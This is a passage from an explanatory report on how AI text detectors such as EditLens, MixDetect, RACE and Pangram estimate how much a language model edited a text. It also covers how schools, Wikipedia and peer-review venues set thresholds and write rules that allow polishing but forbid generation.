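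All these measures count changes regardless of their importance. In the resident's first sentence, deleting "don't" turns "I don't think it saved much" into "I think it saved much". This reverses the main claim of the complaint, but the sentence's edit ratio is only 1/17, or 0.06. If a model instead changes "Somebody should have added that up first" to "Someone ought to have totaled this beforehand", the edit ratio is 1.00, the highest possible value, and the Jaccard distance is 0.92, although the resident's point is the same.

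Cosine distance should handle the synonyms much better, but it could easily overlook the missing "don't", and it would probably also miss Claude's reversal in the self-driving car essay. The distances can still help someone who has both versions decide which edits to read closely.

### Training a model to estimate the change

EditLens estimates the rescaled distance from the finished text alone. Thai and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Three of the four authors work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, so they have a commercial interest in showing that software can measure AI editing.

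The researchers began with product reviews, news, stories and educational web pages that people had written before chatbots became widespread. For each text, a model wrote a counterpart from scratch. Models also edited the human texts using 303 instructions, which ranged from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to "Make this an A paper". Because the researchers had every draft, they could compute the distance between each edited version and its original. They then trained a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict these distances from the finished texts alone.

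The best versions divide the scale into four bands. The model gives each band a probability, and the score is the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. If the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the probabilities are 10, 60, 30 and 0 percent, the score is about 0.43.

Thai and colleagues checked whether the distances match what people notice by having three annotators with long exposure to AI writing each judge 100 sets of texts. Each set contained a human text and two AI-edited versions of similar length, and the annotators chose the version with more AI editing or called a tie. The researchers then treated each distance measure as a fourth annotator and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With ties excluded, alpha was 0.67 for cosine distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams.

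By a common rule of thumb, an agreement of 0.67 is about the lowest that supports even tentative conclusions. This figure also combines the annotators' agreement with each other and their agreement with the measure, so it doesn't isolate how good the measure is. Because the annotators only ranked pairs of edits, their judgments give some support for the order of the scores but none for the particular limits of 0.03 and 0.15.

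Even a perfectly trained model of this kind has a limit, which Thai and colleagues state in their mathematics. Let $X$ be the unknown draft, $y$ the finished text and $\Delta$ the amount of change. The best possible prediction is the average change over all the drafts that could lie behind the text:

$$f^{*}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,y) \mid Y = y]$$

Suppose that half the people who end up with a certain text started from a draft at distance 0.1, and the other half from one at distance 0.7. The best single score for that text is 0.4, which is off by 0.3 for everyone. EditLens can work well because most finished texts contain better clues about how much they were changed, but its score is always an estimate based on how much such texts have usually been changed.

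### How well EditLens works

The table shows F1 scores for sorting texts into three classes.

| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (cosine distance) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GPTZero | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pangram | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

GPTZero and Pangram recognized AI-generated text nearly as well as EditLens did and fell behind it mainly on edited text. This version of Pangram had no middle label, so Thai and colleagues created one by setting two thresholds on its score.

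The two-way results depend on whether AI-edited text is counted as AI or human. When it counted as AI, the best version of EditLens classified 94.0 percent of texts correctly (F1 0.96), and Pangram 80.7 percent. When it counted as human, EditLens classified 96.4 percent correctly (F1 0.94), and Pangram 92.3 percent. Two-label detectors are therefore much better suited to enforcing a rule against generated text than a rule against any AI help.

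These comparisons favor EditLens because the test texts came from the same models and the same kinds of writing as its training texts. Its average F1 in the three-way task fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, which its training data did not include, and to 0.85 on texts from a model whose output it was not trained on.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) got very different results with one of the smaller versions that Thai and colleagues released. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, they tested it on 16 sets of human and machine text and got AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some of those sets contained other languages or text disguised to avoid detection.

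Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested a larger release in *SnapJudge*. At a threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of human texts, it detected between 85 and 99.5 percent of AI text in three outside collections. A user therefore needs to know which version produced a score and whether anyone has tested that version on similar writing.

EditLens tracks the amount of editing better than ordinary detectors do. On the polished texts of APT-Eval, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with Levenshtein distance, compared with 0.62 for Pangram and 0.33 for Binoculars. A correlation of 0.80 still leaves about a third of the variation in distance unexplained, so two texts with the same score can differ considerably in how much a model changed them.

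Thai and colleagues also ran 197 human texts through nine preset commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. The low scores for "Fix any mistakes" are encouraging for writers who only want proofreading, as long as the tool makes only the corrections they asked for.

### Separating how many words changed from how much they changed

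A single score can hide very different kinds of editing. *MixDetect*, released in September 2026, describes a model that makes two predictions for every word: how likely it is that AI editing affected the word ($q_i$), and how large the change was if so ($\mu_i$). The word's score is the product $q_i\mu_i$. For the whole text, the average of $q_i$ is the scope $Q$, the average intensity of the affected words is $M$, and the overall amount of editing is

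$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\mu_i = Q \times M$$

$S$ is 0.1 both when a model lightly rewords half the text, with an intensity of 0.2, and when it completely replaces a tenth of the text. A teacher might regard the first as polishing and the second as a new argument inserted into the student's essay.

To create the training labels, a program aligns each draft with its edited version. It gives every unchanged word an intensity of 0 and every inserted word an intensity of 1. A substituted word gets a value in between, which is higher the less the word resembles, in context, the one it replaced. In the light polish of the library complaint, the model substituted six words and inserted "members". If each substitution had an intensity of 0.2, then $Q$ would be 7/40, $M$ about 0.31 and $S$ about 0.06. The harmless insertion would add 1 to the total intensity, almost as much as the 1.2 from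 the six substitutions together.

Deleted words get no label, because they have no position in the finished text. Deleting "don't" from the resident's first sentence would leave every remaining word labeled 0, and $S$ at 0, even though the edit reverses the claim.

The AUROC for finding edited words is 0.885, but the comparison pools words from different texts. Some of the score may therefore come from distinguishing edited documents from untouched ones, which is easier than finding the edited words within a document.

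The intensity estimates are much rougher, with a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the true values for substituted words. A version that predicted one combined score per word reached an AUROC of 0.945, so separating scope from intensity lowers accuracy.

The average F1 for sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated was 0.916, compared with 0.881 for EditLens on the same test set. But the 0.881 comes from one of the smaller EditLens releases. The full model had scored 0.904, so the improvement over it is slight.

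The more informative tests measure how $S$ changes when someone edits the text again. In one, the students' essays on self-driving cars had an average $S$ of 0.011 both before and after the students revised them, while the AI-edited versions averaged 0.594. In all 86 cases, the AI-edited version scored higher than both of the student's versions. This is an advance because many older detectors change their scores when a human editor improves a text, although *MixDetect* does not report the same test with professional copy-editors.

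When people edited AI-generated text, $S$ usually fell. With the version of the detector trained without AI-generated examples, $S$ fell for 97 percent of texts revised by professional writers, but for only 67 percent of texts in a second collection of expert edits. When another language model edited AI-generated text, the average $S$ rose by between 0.03 and 0.16, depending on the editing model, the instruction and the version of the detector.

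MixDetect's developers regard this last rise as correct behavior. Thai and colleagues ran a similar test on EditLens, found an average score change of −0.05, and regarded the near absence of change as correct. The two judgments can't both be right if the scores measure the same thing. The extent of AI editing is a distance from a human draft, which a model-generated text doesn't have. For these texts, the scores probably measure how much the writing resembles a model's.

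### Who created the text and who edited it

A student who polishes their own essay with a chatbot and a student who rewords a chatbot's essay by hand can both get a middling score from an AI detector, though many teachers would treat them very differently. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called RACE that tries to tell the two cases apart. It sorts texts into four classes: human-written, AI-generated, human-written and polished by AI, and AI-generated but "humanized", meaning reworded to hide the AI's style.

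RACE is based on the assumption that a text's creator determines its logical organization and its last editor determines its wording. It divides the text into short units, mostly clauses, and uses rhetorical structure theory to label how they relate. In the library complaint, "but I don't think it saved much" contrasts with the council's aim of saving money. The paraphrase keeps this contrast with "though I suspect the savings are small". RACE turns the units and relations into a graph, and a neural network passes information along the graph's links, then assigns the text to one of the four classes.

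The assumption has some support. Li and colleagues counted each type of relation in a text and compared the counts by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.92 between human texts and their polished versions, 0.84 between human texts and AI-generated ones, and 0.95 between AI-generated texts and their humanized versions. But the standard deviations were around 0.1, so judging by structure alone would often identify the wrong creator.

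Li and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that only 1 percent of texts from the other classes wrongly received its label. RACE then identified 99 percent of human texts, 84 percent of polished texts, 74 percent of AI-generated texts and 75 percent of humanized texts. An ordinary classifier that used no rhetorical structure identified 68 percent of polished texts. When the researchers removed the relation types from RACE, the share of polished texts it identified fell to 78 percent, so the relation types help, but much of the information RACE uses comes from other sources.

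RACE does much worse on genres it wasn't trained on. When Li and colleagues left one genre at a time out of the training data and tested on it, the average share of texts identified fell from 83 percent to 76 percent for research papers, 60 percent for essays, 44 percent for news and 31 percent for the remaining genre. They tested RACE on a single collection of texts and advise checking its predictions manually before acting on them.

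Even if RACE were reliable, it would only partly establish who authored a text. Organization is closer to a writer's ideas than vocabulary is, but the ideas and the organization can come from different sources. A student could take an argument from a chatbot and organize it alone, or ask the chatbot to put the student's own argument in a better order.

### Detectors that learned only "human" and "AI"

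Some detectors' scores vary with the extent of editing, even though the detectors weren't trained to measure it. Quaremba and colleagues ran texts through an open language model, recorded its internal activations, and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to separate human from machine text. The probe defines a direction in the model's internal space, and a text's score is its position along that direction. On APT-Eval, more heavily polished texts tended to score closer to the machine end. The correlations were strong when the researchers averaged separate probes for each layer of the model, and moderate when they trained one probe on all layers together. They did not compare the probes with dedicated tools such as EditLens.

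SnapJudge reads scientific papers as page images, which preserve the layout of formulas. Huang and colleagues measured the extent of editing with the same rescaled cosine distance that Thai and colleagues use. SnapJudge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.649 with this distance across several collections. The larger EditLens release, which was trained to predict this distance, reached 0.651, and Binoculars reached 0.420.

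However, a detector that ranks texts well can't necessarily tell how much of a single text an AI has changed. Even at a threshold that flagged only 0.005 percent of human passages, Huang and colleagues' detectors flagged 17 to 42 percent of human-written peer reviews that a model had polished. The researchers say the detectors cannot yet reliably separate polished from generated text.

Huang and colleagues then trained versions of the detectors with a third class for polished text. These labeled at most about 2 percent of the polished reviews as AI-generated, but up to 55 percent as human. On recent arXiv papers, they labeled at most 1.1 percent of passages as polished in any month, but up to 31.1 percent as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers now use models for much more than polishing. But all the polished training examples came from one instruction to improve fluency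 and clarity, so the detectors may also fail to recognize the kinds of polishing that researchers request.

Shan and colleagues found that AI editing changed the style of texts differently from AI generation, so edited text does not simply fall on a line between human and machine writing, as the correlations might suggest. AI-generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human texts, which means that their word use was more even. AI-edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their drafts, and their entropy was lower. Editing had its largest effect on lexical density, usually defined as the share of words that carry content. Lexical density contributed little to telling generated text from human text.

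A scale from 0 to 1 can rank edits by size, but a score of 0.5 does not mean the text is halfway to being AI-generated in every respect. Shan and colleagues found that simple style features were better at separating edited from generated text, while neural detectors were better at detecting whether a model had edited a text at all. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

### When the same article is 85 or 15 percent human

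The methods so far estimate how much a model changed. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, instead try to measure what the person contributed. Their method uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a text's probability under a language model. Let $I(y)$ be the surprisal of the finished text on its own and $I(y \mid x)$ its surprisal once the model has seen the person's input $x$. The score is

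$$\phi(x,y) = 1 - \frac{I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

The score is the share of a text's surprisal that the person's input accounts for. If the surprisal is 100 without the input and 40 when the model is given the input, the score is 60 percent. The score is high when a person supplies a full draft for polishing, because the draft makes the polished version easy to predict, and low when the person supplies only a title, which reveals little about the article the model writes from it. The score agreed with 96 percent of people's judgments about which of two texts had the greater human contribution.

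In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (October 2026), Amin, Lu and Yin show how a text's predictability can fail to track how much a person contributed to it. They gave models the titles of news stories and asked for articles that included eight meaningless strings, such as "PX-7A9-A11". They then scored each article twice, once counting the whole prompt as the person's input and once counting only the title request. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles averaged 85 percent human with the whole prompt and 15 percent without the strings. Across the seven models tested, each model's average gap was between 51 and 84 percentage points.

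The reason is that the score weights each part of a text by its surprisal. If part $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the total surprisal and a score of $\phi_k$ on its own, then

$$\phi(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40, followed by random strings with a surprisal of 100 and a score of 0.95. Weighted by surprisal, the total score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51. The strings add nothing to the article but raise the human share by 11 points. If the evaluator doesn't see them in the prompt, they are still very surprising but count as the model's contribution. By the same logic, a case number in the resident's letter could count for more than the observation about the heating.

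Xie and colleagues also estimate the human contribution when only the finished text is available, using $1 - b/\bar{I}$, where $\bar{I}$ is the average surprisal per token and $b$ is a constant. Since $\bar{I}$ is the log-perplexity that simple detectors use, this estimate ranks texts exactly as those detectors do. In the earlier calculation for the library complaint, correcting four spelling errors lowered the average surprisal from 2.94 to 2.37. With $b$ at 0.5, the correction would reduce the resident's estimated contribution from 83 to 79 percent, even if the resident had made it personally. When Amin and colleagues added the eight strings to articles by another model, the average estimate rose from 36 to 68 percent.

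The attack matters less for honest light rewriting than these figures suggest. A person who supplies a complete draft already gets a high score when the evaluator can see the draft, and Amin and colleagues found that adding strings in such cases gained nothing. The attack benefits people who supply very little and want it to look like more. Random codes in a news story are easy to notice, and subtler tricks, such as requiring rare words, had little or no effect in early tests with one model.

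### What the criticism reaches

The trick with copied strings works against scores that compare a text's probability with and without a prompt, and also against the version that needs no prompt, because rare strings raise any measure of average surprisal. It does not work against Levenshtein or Jaccard distance, which count an improbable string as one word like any other. EditLens, MixDetect, RACE, the linear probes and SnapJudge don't use a prompt or weight words by surprisal. Strange strings might still shift their scores, but Amin and colleagues did not test this.

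The second argument applies much more widely. Suppose one resident writes the library complaint and asks a chatbot to polish it. Another asks a chatbot for a complaint, pastes the result into a new conversation as a "draft", and asks for the same polish. The request to polish, the draft and the finished letter are identical in both cases, so any method that relies only on these, however good, must give both residents the same score. If the first resident's contribution is $c$ and the second's is 0, that score is wrong by at least $c/2$ for one of them.

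This applies even to comparing a text with its original draft, which shows how much changed after the draft existed but not who wrote the draft. However, this is a claim about the worst case. If few people disguise generated text as a draft, a method can still be accurate on average, which is enough for a survey of AI editing across thousands of papers but not for accusing one student.

Amin and colleagues also criticize inferring authorship from a score. A teacher makes this inference by reading an EditLens score of 0.2 as "80 percent the student's own work." Thai and colleagues state that EditLens predicts the amount of change and does not attribute authorship, and *MixDetect* warns against using its estimates as the sole basis for decisions about misconduct. Amin and colleagues recommend revision histories, as Karr and colleagues do, and also authenticated logs of conversations with the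 model. A student can still retype a chatbot's essay, but a history that shows an argument developing over several days provides evidence about who wrote the draft that a score of the finished essay cannot.

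## Setting the point at which an edit counts

A teacher who allows spelling corrections but forbids new arguments has decided how much AI editing matters, a value judgment that depends on what the assignment is for. A teacher who relies on a detector must also decide which score to act on. That decision is about which errors to accept, because almost any threshold will flag some students who followed the rule and miss some who broke it. A school that treats every score above 0.5 as AI-written has made both decisions, perhaps without realizing that it has decided how much editing matters.

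Write $e$ for the extent of AI editing in a text, $e^*$ for the most that the rule allows, $s$ for the detector's score and $\tau$ for the threshold. The two error rates are then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr[s \ge \tau \mid e \le e^*], \qquad \text{FNR} = \Pr[s < \tau \mid e > e^*]$$

The value of $\tau$ determines which texts the detector flags. Moving $e^*$ changes which of those flags are mistakes, even though every score stays the same. Using a single number for $e$ is a simplification, since a tiny edit can reverse a claim, but any rule that separates permitted edits from forbidden ones also simplifies.

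### The same flags under two rules

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector. The mix of essays and the flag rates in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of essay | Number | Assumed flag rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 700 | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| Lightly polished | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| AI-generated | 100 | 87% | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 250.5 |

If polished essays count as human, 163.5 of the roughly 250 flags are wrong, or about 65 percent. If they count as AI, only the 3.5 flags on unaided essays are wrong, or about 1 percent.

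Making the detector more accurate on unaided writing would hardly help a school that allows polishing. Even if the detector never flagged an unaided essay, 160 of the remaining 247 flags would be wrong, which is still about 65 percent. The number of polished essays matters much more. Under the permissive rule, about 34 percent of the flags would be wrong with 50 polished essays and 850 unaided ones, and 79 percent would be wrong with 400 polished and 500 unaided.

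The same dependence appears in real detector results. Shan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the texts that were not AI-generated, then counted how many AI-generated texts it caught. One of the smaller EditLens models caught 98.7 percent when the other texts were all unaided human writing, but only 6.9 percent when they were AI-edited. Many edited texts score about as high as generated ones, so a threshold high enough to flag only 1 percent of the edited texts also missed nearly all the generated ones.

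Their simple classifier, which uses 14 features of style, caught 80.1 percent in the first case and 78.5 percent in the second. A school that forbids only generated text might therefore do better with this simpler tool. Averaging the two scores worked even better, catching 86.7 percent of generated texts when the others were AI-edited. But most of the edits in this collection were heavy, so the gap would probably be smaller for light edits.

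### Why a higher threshold changes so little

Raising the threshold does not always fix the problem for a school that gets too many wrong flags. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite abstracts, and the rewritten abstracts show why.

In the "refine" condition, the model saw only the abstract and had to make at least some changes, even if the abstract was already good. In two other conditions, the model either rewrote the abstract with access to the whole article or wrote a new one from the article alone. The table gives results for the 336 abstracts from 2023–25. The last column pools all three kinds of model output.

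| Detector | Threshold | Refined abstracts flagged | Untouched abstracts flagged | Model outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.4 | 85.1% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| Pangram | 0.5 | 80.1% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Pangram | 0.6 | 79.8% | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| GPTZero | 0.4 | 49.4% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.5 | 48.5% | 8.9% | 38.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.6 | 48.2% | 8.6% | 38.6% |

Raising a threshold only affects texts whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of texts flagged at threshold $\tau$, then

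$$F(0.5) - F(0.6) = \Pr[0.5 \le s < 0.6]$$

Each detector placed just one of the 336 refined abstracts in this range. Pangram placed 17 between 0.4 and 0.5, and GPTZero placed 3. Pangram gave three-quarters of the refined abstracts a score of about 0.94 or higher, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged at least 75 percent of them.

The choice of threshold matters much more near the ends of the scale. Thai and colleagues found that the best threshold for an earlier version of Pangram on their own collection of texts was 0.001 when edited text counted as AI and 0.998 when it counted as human. Two schools using the same detector but different rules on edited text would therefore need thresholds at opposite ends of the scale, and the usual 0.5 would suit neither. A small change in the detector's scores could also make thresholds this extreme unreliable.

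At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the refined versions of the 2013–15 abstracts and none of the originals. Yet its AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.98, so most of the unflagged versions must have scored above nearly all the originals. A school that forbids any AI editing could use a threshold close to 0 to catch many similar texts that a threshold of 0.5 would miss.

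Karr and colleagues also argue that no threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps all three rates in the table low. But no detector could do that at any threshold, because the table counts the refined abstracts as human in one column and as AI in the last, where they make up a third of the model outputs. A detector that flagged all the other model outputs but only 5 percent of the refined abstracts would still miss 32 percent of the total.

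In their appendix, Karr and colleagues report that Pangram, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 80 percent of the refined abstracts and missed the other 20 percent. They warn against treating the two figures as errors of the same kind.

Changing the threshold doesn't help with disguised text either. Karr and colleagues ran every version through Undetectable AI, a program that rewords text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged no more than about 4 percent of the model outputs. At least three-quarters of Pangram's scores rounded to 0.000, the same as for most human originals, so lowering the threshold would not have separated them. Someone who openly polishes their own draft can therefore be much more likely to be flagged than someone who generates a text and disguises it.

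### Choosing the tolerated error first

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose starting with the error an institution can accept. It first sets a policy cap, such as a false-positive rate of at most 0.5 percent. For each detector, it then finds the lowest threshold that stays within the cap on a sample of human texts. Finally, it chooses the detector that misses the fewest AI texts at that threshold. For detector $d$ and cap $\alpha$, the steps are

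$$\tau_d(\alpha) = \min\{\tau : \text{FPR}_d(\tau) \le \alpha\}, \qquad d^* = \arg\min_d \text{FNR}_d(\tau_d(\alpha))$$

Capping the share of unaided texts that a detector may wrongly flag makes detectors comparable, even though a score of 0.7 can mean different things on different products. It also lets people discuss how much error to tolerate without knowing anything about scores. A school that receives 2,000 unaided essays a year and sets a cap of 0.5 percent accepts that the detector may wrongly flag about 10 of them.

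Jabarian and Imas tested the method on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. Four language models each wrote an equal number of passages to match. The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector missed, from the easiest model to the hardest.

| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
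| Originality.AI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero was useless under the stricter cap on false positives but very good under the looser one, because its scores also cluster at the extremes. It wrongly flagged 14 human passages (0.71 percent) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages apparently scored as high as the AI ones, so GPTZero could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing.

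At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3 and 2.7 percent of the AI ones. Having no false positives is a strong result, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent. The sample is too small to test the study's strictest cap on false positives, 0.01 percent, because a single mistake amounts to 0.05 percent. Pangram made one mistake under that cap and so exceeded it.

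These near-zero error rates are consistent with Pangram's high flag rates on polished text, because the passages were either written without AI or fully generated. A newer version of Pangram did about as well on Karr and colleagues' untouched abstracts from 2013–15 and on those the model wrote from the articles. Jabarian and Imas's tests give evidence for the first and third rows of the table in the school example, but not the second.

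According to the research organization Epoch AI, Pangram says it keeps false positives low partly through hard-negative mining, which means finding human texts that its detector mistakes for AI writing and training the detector on them. This training can protect polished drafts only if the developer counts them as human.

Jabarian and Imas recognize that institutions may want to treat grammar correction, rephrasing and full generation differently. They suggest a strict cap for education, arguing that a detector would then be unlikely to flag help from tools such as Grammarly. This is plausible for simple corrections, but a cap based only on unaided texts doesn't guarantee the same for heavier polishing.

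Including polished texts in the sample would fix that problem but make the threshold too high. In the school example, 200 of the 900 essays that count as human under the permissive rule are polished. If a quarter of those received Pangram's maximum score, as at least a quarter of the refined abstracts did, these 50 essays would make up 5.6 percent of the human sample. To meet a cap of 0.5 percent, the school would have to set the threshold above the scores of most generated essays too.

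A cap also applies only to texts like those in the sample. At the same threshold, Pangram flagged 92 percent of the refined theology abstracts from 2023–25 and 70 percent of those in computer science. A university that allows polishing and sets one cap for all departments could therefore stay within the cap on average but exceed it in theology.

Disguised text also needs separate testing. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 5 percent of passages in any genre after the program StealthGPT had reworded them. In Karr and colleagues' test, a later version of Pangram missed almost all the text reworded by another program, Undetectable AI. The two tests used different texts and rewording programs, so a good result against one program does not guarantee a good result against another.

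### A single cut, three labels or a continuous score

If an institution sets a single threshold in advance, the person handling a case only has to check which side of it the score is on. This is consistent and easy to explain, but with a threshold of 0.5, essays that score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite results.

Few texts score near the middle on detectors such as Pangram, but this doesn't mean that borderline edits are rare. A text can score near either end of the scale even when a teacher would find the edit hard to classify.

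Adding a third label creates a second boundary, so someone has to decide how much editing moves a text out of "human", how much moves it into "AI", and what to do with the texts in between. According to Napier, GPTZero set both boundaries by edit distance when it built its "AI Polished" category, discarding edited texts that had changed too little or too much.

In a test on 10,000 documents, GPTZero labeled 65 percent of the AI-edited texts as mixed, 24 percent as AI and 11 percent as human. At those rates, it would label 48 of the 200 polished essays in the school example as AI, compared with 160 flagged under the single cut. With the other rates unchanged, the share of wrong AI labels under the permissive rule would fall from 65 to 37 percent. The real improvement could be smaller, because part of GPTZero's test came from collections it built by discarding the texts nearest the boundaries.

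The middle label can also be too broad to determine whether an edit counts. Shan and colleagues divided the smaller EditLens model's scores into three zones, with boundaries at 0.16 and 0.63, and used these zones to classify AI edits of human drafts.

| Kind or amount of editing | Human zone | AI-edited zone | AI-generated zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and mechanics | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| Paraphrasing | 5% | 75% | 20% |
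| Structure and organization | 4% | 62% | 35% |
| Edit ratio of 0–20% | 58% | 42% | 0.1% |
| Edit ratio of 20–40% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| Edit ratio of 60–80% | 1% | 60% | 39% |

Almost none of the smallest edits fell in the AI-generated zone. But most grammar edits and most paraphrases fell in the same middle zone, so a teacher who allows grammar edits and forbids paraphrasing would learn little from the label "AI-edited". The result also depended on which model did the editing. 40 percent of Llama's edits fell in the AI-generated zone, compared with 12 percent of GPT-OSS's.

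A continuous score, such as EditLens's estimate of how much a model changed, keeps more information than a label. A teacher can see that essays scoring 0.19 and 0.21 are close and ask both students for their drafts. People can also use the same detector with a low limit for a poetry contest and a higher one for a lab report. But the person deciding has to know what the score measures and choose a limit that fits the purpose.

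Researchers can easily base the threshold on something other than when editing starts to matter. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, researchers ran 490,000 web pages through the smaller EditLens model and counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as showing "meaningful" signs of AI authorship or editing. They chose 0.2 to bring the results close to those from Pangram 3.3's labels. This choice is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it doesn't establish that editing starts to matter at 0.2.

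The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of the 62,370 pages that researchers ran through both. However, both detectors classified most pages as human-written, so chance alone would have produced about 90 percent agreement. Pew Research Center cautions against treating the result for any one page as definitive.

Even a precise estimate of editing would not tell a teacher whether to accuse a student. That depends on the probability $p$ that the student broke the rule and on how bad each mistake would be. If a false accusation has cost $C_{FP}$ and a missed violation has cost $C_{FN}$, accusing the student is the better choice only when

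$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation, $p$ has to exceed 90 percent. In the school example, a flag alone puts $p$ at about 99 percent if the school forbids polishing, but only 35 percent if the school allows it.

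## Rules that allow polishing but forbid generation

English Wikipedia and several scientific conferences let people use a language model to polish text they wrote themselves, but not to supply the content. These rules set no limit on a detector's score, so anyone can follow them without running a detector. Enforcing them is harder, because whoever checks the text usually sees only the finished version.

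### Wikipedia's exception for copyedits

In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the guideline did not cover changes to existing articles and that many editors saw it as a placeholder. On March 20, 2026, volunteer editors accepted a stricter rule that prohibits using models to "generate or rewrite article content" (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Because it includes the word "rewrite", the rule also bans pasting an existing article into a chatbot and asking for a smoother version.

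Adair writes that the rule had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. This is consistent with the 40 to 2 vote reported in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, which credits the count to 404 Media.

The rule has an exception for translating articles from other language editions and another for copyediting. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the copyediting exception as it stood a week after the vote. Editors may use models "to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing" and may incorporate some of the suggestions after human review, "provided the LLM does not introduce content of its own". (LLM stands for large language model.)

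Wikipedia's LLM guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, allows "basic copyedits", but an earlier version allowed "refinements". A paraphrase of an editor's own paragraph could pass as a refinement, but it is hard to call it a basic copyedit, and it looks much more like the rewriting that the rule forbids.

Under the exception, authorship depends mostly on who supplies the ideas and who controls the changes. The editor must provide the content and decide which suggestions to accept. Choosing among suggestions is harder when a chatbot returns a new version without marking its changes.

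The guideline warns that models can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Suppose an editor cites two surveys and writes that a river had 20 otters in 2015 and 14 in 2019. A model polishes this to "the otter population fell steadily from 20 in 2015 to 14 in 2019". The surveys support everything except "steadily", because two counts cannot show what happened in between. An editor who checks only the grammar would probably accept the change.

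The earlier text of the guideline acknowledges that some people write like language models, and it requires more evidence than style before anyone sanctions an editor. It recommends checking whether the editor's text follows Wikipedia's content policies and looking at their other recent edits. A high detector score would therefore not be enough to sanction someone.

Wikipedia can be this cautious because its articles must be based on published sources. Another editor can check "steadily" against the surveys without knowing who or what wrote it. But a model can produce text much faster than volunteers can verify it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". A suspected bot had written several articles earlier that month. A ban on generated text gives editors a reason to remove such material without first disproving each claim.

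*AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lebleu as saying that editors' "cautious optimism" was turning to "genuine worry". David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule isn't strict enough.

Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. The warning doesn't depend on style, so formal writing alone won't trigger it. But the metadata shows that the text passed through a chatbot, which the rule sometimes allows. An editor who pastes back a paragraph that a chatbot proofread can therefore trigger the same warning as one who pastes in a generated article.

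### The same boundary in peer review

Conferences and journals ask researchers to review one another's papers, and many now have rules on how these reviewers may use language models. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, describe two common kinds. Some venues forbid any use. Others, including the machine-learning conference ICLR and the publisher Taylor & Francis, allow reviewers to paraphrase and correct their reviews with a model as long as the arguments are their own. (Rounak Saha, the first-named author, is not the Saha who built APT-Eval with Feizi.)

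In 2026, another large machine-learning conference, ICML, used both kinds of rule at once. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines the results. The table compares ICML's two rules with Wikipedia's and with the 2025 reviewer rule of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

| Rule | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, articles | Basic copyedits to the editor's own writing, after human review | Generating or rewriting article content |
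| EMNLP 2025, reviews | Paraphrasing, grammar checks, proofreading | Using a model for the content of the review |
| ICML 2026 "permissive", reviews | Polishing the review; help with understanding the paper and related work | Judging the paper, suggesting points or an outline, writing the review |
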